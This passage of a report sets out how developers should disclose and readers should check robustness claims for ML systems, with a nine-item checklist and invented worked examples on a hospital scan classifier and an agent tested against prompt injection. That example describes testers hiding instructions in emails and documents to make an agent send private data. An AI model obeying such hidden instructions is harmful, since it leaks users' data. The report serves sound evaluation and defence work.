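Published guidance covers much of the list. Owotogbe and colleagues set out requirements for audits, and Staufer and colleagues cover the evaluators and their working conditions. Two checklists for conference papers deal with experiments. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) study one, the NLP Reproducibility Checklist for research on language processing, in *Reproducibility in NLP*. *Rollout Cards* (2026) includes a completed copy of the other, from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The last column of the table contains inferences from the experiments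 in earlier sections, not published requirements.

| Item | Published source | What it asks for | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Owotogbe and colleagues | System, types of change, failure modes, justified exclusions | None |
| 2. Method | NLP Reproducibility Checklist | Description of the algorithm, best settings | Uncertainty set or perturbation set, in words |
| 3. Data and stage | NLP Reproducibility Checklist | Data splits, exclusions, processing | Stage of training and everything that came after it |
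| 4. Baseline | NLP Reproducibility Checklist | Number of search trials, ranges, selection rule | The same effort for the baseline, with one change at a time |
| 5. Results | NeurIPS checklist | Error bars, their source and their calculation | Counts and a paired comparison |
| 6. Limits of the gain | Owotogbe and colleagues | Limitations and remaining risks | Conditions where the lead over the baseline shrinks |
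| 7. Costs | Owotogbe and colleagues | Trade-offs with accuracy, fairness, cost and other properties | Refusals of harmless requests |
| 8. Testers and access | Staufer and colleagues | Expertise, payment, access, resources | Access to the baseline as well as the product |
| 9. Version and date | Owotogbe and colleagues | Events that trigger a new assessment | An expiry date for attack results |

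### The claim, the method and the data

The claim should name the system, the output that stays stable, and the changes it covers and excludes. Developers can easily forget to name the output when a system has several. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked models that compare two overhead images of the same place. These models mark the pixels where the land has changed, then label what was there before and after. The attacks could badly corrupt the final labels while the map of changed pixels stayed comparatively stable. A developer who measured only that map could truthfully report robustness and still mislead anyone who relies on the labels. An attack on one image could also corrupt the labels for the other, so the developer should specify which inputs the attacker can alter.

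A good description of the method would let another team write down the loss function, the uncertainty or perturbation set, and the settings listed in the two sections on methods. Readers given only a name such as "DRO" may assume that the training covered the change they worry about, such as a new scanner.

The developer should also list the data it used for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. Otherwise, readers may think a hospital in the test is new to the model when the developer had already used its data. They may also treat attacks as new when the same program generated both the attacks and the training examples. Later fine-tuning can undo some of the effect of robustness training, so the developer should name every step that came after that training and confirm that it ran the test after the last step.

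### A baseline tuned with equal effort

The developer needs an ablation to show that the method improved robustness. An ablation is a comparison that removes one component and keeps everything else the same. For group DRO, that means training the same network on the same cases with the ordinary loss, for the same number of updates, and choosing the final model by the same rule. Without an ablation, readers may credit the method with a gain that came from a larger network or more data.

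The effect of adversarial training is harder to isolate for an agent. The training examples often show the agent ignoring an attack and finishing the user's task, so they teach the task as well as resistance. A control model trained without these conversations would lack both kinds of training. A better control is trained on the same conversations with the malicious text removed.

Unequal tuning can produce a gain by itself. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's accuracy varies across settings with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the best of five settings will be about 2.3 points above the mean on average, and the best of 50 about 4.5 points above it. A developer who tries five settings for the baseline and 50 for its own method should therefore expect a lead of about 2.2 points.

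The NLP Reproducibility Checklist lists the number of trials, the range of each setting and the rule for choosing among them as items to report. Reporting these separately for the baseline would reveal an imbalance in tuning effort. Developers should say whether "equal effort" means the same number of trials or the same computing time, because the two differ a lot when one method is much slower.

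### Uncertainty and the limits of the gain

The NeurIPS checklist asks authors to state what their error bars capture, such as different training runs or different test cases, and how they calculated them. They should also say whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. With 16 training runs and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the mean is 0.5 points, so a reader who confuses the two will misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of four. The checklist also warns against symmetric bars that include impossible values. An attack success rate of "1% ± 2%", for example, would include negative rates.

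Reporting counts prevents many of these problems. A reader can calculate both the percentage and the margin of error from "330 of 400 scans", but can't calculate the margin of error from "82.5%" alone. If the developer ran two models on the same cases, it should also report how often each was right when the other was wrong, and the hospital example below explains why.

A gain measured under one condition may shrink under another. For example, a new method might beat the baseline by six points under light noise but only match it under heavy noise. Curves of performance against severity, like those from Mohammadi and Zarei's seizure software, show this only if the developer plots both its own model and the baseline. A developer who reports a single noise level can pick the one with the widest gap, and readers will assume that the gap holds at other levels.

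### Costs, testers and dates

The developer should report clean accuracy, refusals of harmless requests and compute for both the new model and the baseline. Without these figures, a buyer may choose a more robust model and never learn that it makes more everyday errors. Compute includes both training and use, and the two can differ widely. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute once, while randomised smoothing adds work to every prediction.

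Readers also need to know who ran the tests and what those people could see. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three types of access:

| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs in reply to the tester's own inputs | Accuracy on new cases, success of new attacks |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | Gradient attacks, signs of gradient masking |
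| Outside-the-box | Code, data, documents, internal test results | Whether the baseline was fair and the test data were new |

White-box access isn't enough to check a claim about a training method. A tester with the weights can attack the finished model in every known way but still can't tell how it would have performed with ordinary training. To find that out, the tester needs the baseline model or the developer's training records. If a developer reports only that "independent experts had full access", readers could assume that the experts checked the cause of a gain when they may have checked only its size.

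The version and date stop people from applying an old result to a new product. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a new assessment when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change. Triggers for reassessment work best when they are events somebody will notice, such as "any new scanner model at a customer's site" or "any further fine-tuning". Attack test results also need an expiry date, because attackers improve even when the product stays the same.

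### Worked example: a scan classifier for four hospitals

In this invented example, a company trains a classifier on scans from four hospitals and tests it on 4,000 new scans from the same hospitals, 400 of them from hospital D. It trains the same network with three methods, tries 50 combinations of settings for each, and chooses the final models by their accuracy on separate validation data at the hospital where each does worst. Hospital D has the lowest accuracy under all three methods.

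| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy at hospital D | Correct at hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.0% | 74.0% | 296 of 400 |
| Rebalanced data | 91.0% | 81.0% | 324 of 400 |
| Group DRO | 90.5% | 82.5% | 330 of 400 |

Accuracy at the worst hospital rose by 8.5 points, but rebalancing the data achieves 7 of those points without distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Only the remaining 1.5 points, or six scans, could be due to group DRO's changing weights. The marketing department's proposed announcement that "distributionally robust optimisation raised accuracy at the worst hospital by 8.5 points" therefore credits DRO with too much of the gain.

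The gain from rebalancing is fairly secure. If we treat the two results as separate samples of 400, the margin of error is about 5.8 points, so the 7-point gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 12.8 points. The difference between rebalancing and group DRO is 1.5 points, well within its margin of about 5.4 points.

That second margin may be too wide, because both models classified the same 400 scans. Scans that both models get right, or both get wrong, can't be used to tell which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the scans on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of those scans. The table shows three ways group DRO could have classified six more scans correctly than the other model.

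| Only group DRO right | Only rebalancing right | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 23 | 17 | 43% |

The first row would be reasonable evidence that the group DRO model is better at hospital D, while the last row would be almost no evidence. All three rows give accuracies of 82.5% and 81.0%, so readers can't tell them apart unless the company publishes the disagreements. If the last row is correct, the company would need about 1,700 scans from hospital D, instead of 400, to reduce the margin of error to 1.5 points.

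Even the first row would only compare two trained models. To attribute the lead to the method, the company has to repeat the training from several random starting points. Suppose that in five pairs of runs, group DRO's lead at hospital D is 3, −1, 2, 4 and −0.5 points. The average is still 1.5 points, but the 95% margin of error is 2.7 points, so rebalancing might well do better in the next pair of runs.

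The loss of average accuracy is better established. Across all 4,000 scans, Group DRO is 1.5 points less accurate than ERM, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Since hospital D supplied a tenth of the scans, accuracy at the other three hospitals must have dropped from 94.0% to about 91.4%. Group DRO makes fewer errors than ERM overall only if hospital D supplies more than about 23% of the scans.

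The data support this claim:

> We trained version 2 of the classifier with group DRO. Of the four hospitals that supplied training data, its accuracy is lowest at hospital D, where it labels 82.5% of scans correctly (330 of 400 test scans; 95% interval 79% to 86%). The same network with ordinary training and equal tuning scores 74.0% there. Rebalancing the training data gives 81.0%, and we can't yet tell whether group DRO improves on that. Version 2's average accuracy is 90.5%, compared with 92.0% for ordinary training. We have not tested the classifier at any other hospital.

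After writing this, the company might reasonably decide to sell the rebalanced model instead. It has the higher average accuracy, and nobody has shown that it is worse at hospital D.

### Worked example: "adversarially trained to block 99% of prompt injections"

This second claim is also invented, though it resembles real ones. It contains a number, so it looks easier to test than "robust", but it leaves out nearly everything a tester would need:

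- whether 99% is a test result or only the aim of the training;
- whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios, and how many attempts the attacker had in each scenario;
- who wrote the attacks, and whether they wrote them for this version;
- where the attacker could place text, what counted as success, and who or what judged it;
- whether any filters were switched on;
- how the same model does without adversarial training;
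- how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes;
- the number of tests, the version and the date.

Suppose the developer's records fill these gaps. Testers made 20 attempts in each of 400 scenarios, and 80 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded. The developer can therefore say that 99% of attempts failed. But the successes came from 36 different scenarios, so an attacker with 20 attempts got through in 9% of them. The full claim would read:

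> In September 2026, outside testers attacked version 5 of the agent in 400 scenarios by hiding instructions in emails and shared documents. They could adapt their attacks to the agent's behaviour and had 20 attempts in each scenario. Activity logs recorded whether the agent sent private data to the attacker. With the input filter off, version 5 sent private data at least once in 36 scenarios (9%). A control version, identical except that it had no adversarial training, did so in 88 (22%). With the filter on, version 5 did so in 12 (3%). With the filter on and no attack, version 5 completed 372 of 400 ordinary tasks, and the control version completed 380.

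The new claim sounds less impressive but supports a stronger conclusion. Adversarial training reduced the share of vulnerable scenarios by 13 percentage points, plus or minus about 5. The original sentence gave no evidence of any reduction. The eight extra failures on ordinary tasks may be due to chance, and the developer could run a paired test on those tasks to find out more.

### The order of checks

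A reader judging a disclosure can start with checks that take minutes and move on to longer ones only if the claim passes and the stakes justify the effort.

1. Read the claim by itself. If it doesn't name a system, a type of change and a level of performance, no test could contradict it.
2. Compare the version, settings and safeguards in the test with those of the product on offer. If they differ, the result belongs to another system.
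3. Look for the baseline's result and for performance on ordinary data or harmless requests. If the baseline is missing, ignore any credit that the developer gives to its training method.
4. Find the counts and calculate the margin of error. Check whether a percentage refers to attempts, scenarios, patients or groups.
5. Follow the references, which may take an hour. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) describe papers whose authors answered a question about the risks of their work by citing a section on limitations. Some of those sections discussed only technical details.
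6. Ask the developer for its tuning records and for both models' answers to each test case. The paired test itself takes seconds, but the developer may take weeks to reply or refuse.
7. Run a small new test through the product's normal interface. A hospital could label 200 of its own recent scans, which would measure an accuracy of about 80% to within five or six points.
8. Pay specialists to attack the system with access to its weights, or to retrain the baseline. This may take weeks and a large budget, so it makes sense mainly where failures could do serious harm.

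The sentence about 99% of prompt injections fails at the first step. The hospital announcement would fail at the third, because it leaves out the rebalanced baseline and the loss of average accuracy. A failed check means the evidence doesn't support the claim. The system may still be robust, so a buyer who needs it can ask for better evidence before rejecting it.

### Secrecy, training targets and cost

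Developers object that detailed disclosures help attackers. A published list of successful attacks or a filter's exact rules certainly could. The usual reply is to write separate versions for separate readers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommends this approach in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), with some information for the public and sensitive details only for trusted groups, including government. For a robustness claim, the versions might look like this:

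| Version | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public | The nine items, with results as counts and attacks described by type |
| Auditor | The attacks that worked, answers to each test case, tuning records, the baseline model |
| Regulator | The auditor's findings, signed test reports, weaknesses that the developer hasn't yet fixed |

Staufer and colleagues add that developers can black out sensitive passages, as other fields have long done. Neither source tests whether the recommended separate versions keep attackers out or readers informed. Developers can also hide embarrassing results in the private versions. Voluntary disclosure can vary widely, as NTIA illustrates with Meta's documentation, which listed the sources of the first LLaMA model's training data with percentages but for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Readers of such documents can't tell whether a developer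 is hiding information or doesn't have it. The public version should therefore mark each omission, give the reason and name who has seen the missing part.

The second objection is that developers will train on any test that becomes public. The evidence for this is stronger with attacks than with natural changes. Google's old attacks made Gemini 2.5 look far safer than new ones did, whereas researchers have reused the main photograph benchmarks for a decade with little overfitting. Test organisers can publish their procedure and a few examples while keeping the remaining cases secret. But secrecy can keep developers from investigating surprising results, as Anthropic found with Gray Swan's hidden scenarios. A sensible compromise is to release cases once newer ones have replaced them.

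Much of the disclosure takes only writing time, so even small developers can afford that part, and software can help with it. *CheckSupport* (2026) describes a language-model tool that runs on the user's own computer and fills in reporting checklists for scientific manuscripts. It completed 88% of items correctly, and its mistakes mostly concerned information that authors had only implied or had scattered over several sections. A tool like this can find a baseline in the developer's files only if the developer has trained one.

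Testing costs more, and the amount of testing should depend on the risk. Owotogbe and colleagues want audits to be practical for organisations with different resources, though they don't say how much testing is enough. A company that sorts holiday photographs could only compare its model with one trained on data rebalanced by subsampling, which takes much less time than group DRO. The maker of the scan classifier should also pay for a test at a fifth hospital. A developer that can't afford an attack test can always state that it ran none and claim nothing about attacks.

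### Whether checklists improve reporting

The most serious objection is that people will fill in the nine items without thinking. Jinnath and Zhao found many cases of this in the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Authors who answered "no" to a question about good practice had to explain why. Of the 2,074 explanations, 213 were empty and 721 had ten words or fewer. Length is a crude measure, because "We collected no new data" might be a good answer. But the authors apparently knew that their answers would be public, so publication alone doesn't seem to make people careful.

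Some answers are also wrong. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors said that their code was available for 38.8% of submissions. The share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. In their own study of 10,405 conference submissions, papers with "yes" to every question were accepted less often than the trend predicted, and they suspect that some of those answers were inaccurate. They also found signs that authors reported more details after the checklist was introduced. But that comparison relies on authors' own answers for the later papers and researchers' manual checks for the earlier ones, so overclaiming could explain part of the improvement.

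Reviewers disagree about whether such checklists help them. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 said the checklist answers were useful for judging a paper. In Magnusson and colleagues' later data, a majority called the checklist useful.

The evidence is better in medicine and biology, where researchers have run randomised trials. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups. The journal PLOS ONE asked authors in one group to complete a reporting checklist and handled the other group as usual. Nobody checked the completed checklists against the manuscripts. Among the accepted papers, none in either group met all 38 requirements. The only clear improvement was in describing how the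 animals were kept, which 74.1% of papers in the checklist group did adequately, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested whether having someone check manuscripts for missing information improves reporting. Their trial, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, covered 24 clinical trial reports submitted to BMJ Open, each with a completed checklist. For half of them, an expert in the reporting guidelines checked the manuscript for eight important items and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. After revision, these manuscripts adequately reported an average of 1.43 more items than the others, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 2.58. The check took 87 minutes on average. The trial was small, with one journal and one checker. The journal also rejected six manuscripts before revision, so the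 researchers had to estimate those manuscripts' scores.

Help with the writing has produced mixed results. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave health researchers an article template with the reporting requirements built in. Those who used it reported 57% of the required items completely, compared with 50% in a group that was given general advice and told which guideline suited each study. But only 37 of the 130 participants returned a manuscript, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 18 points, so the template could have helped a good deal or not at all. They also describe an earlier trial in which a writing tool helped students in a supervised session, and another at 46 journals in which an online checklist made no difference.

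Together, the trials suggest that a checklist works better when a knowledgeable person compares it with the evidence and can ask for changes. That is harder to arrange for a robustness disclosure than for a journal article, because a company publishes its own system card and no editor can refuse an incomplete one. Customers, auditors or regulators have to press for changes instead. The checker should start with the baseline, the counts and the version, because mistakes there can invalidate the whole claim. The check would probably take longer than 87 minutes, since it would involve opening test logs as well as reading a manuscript.
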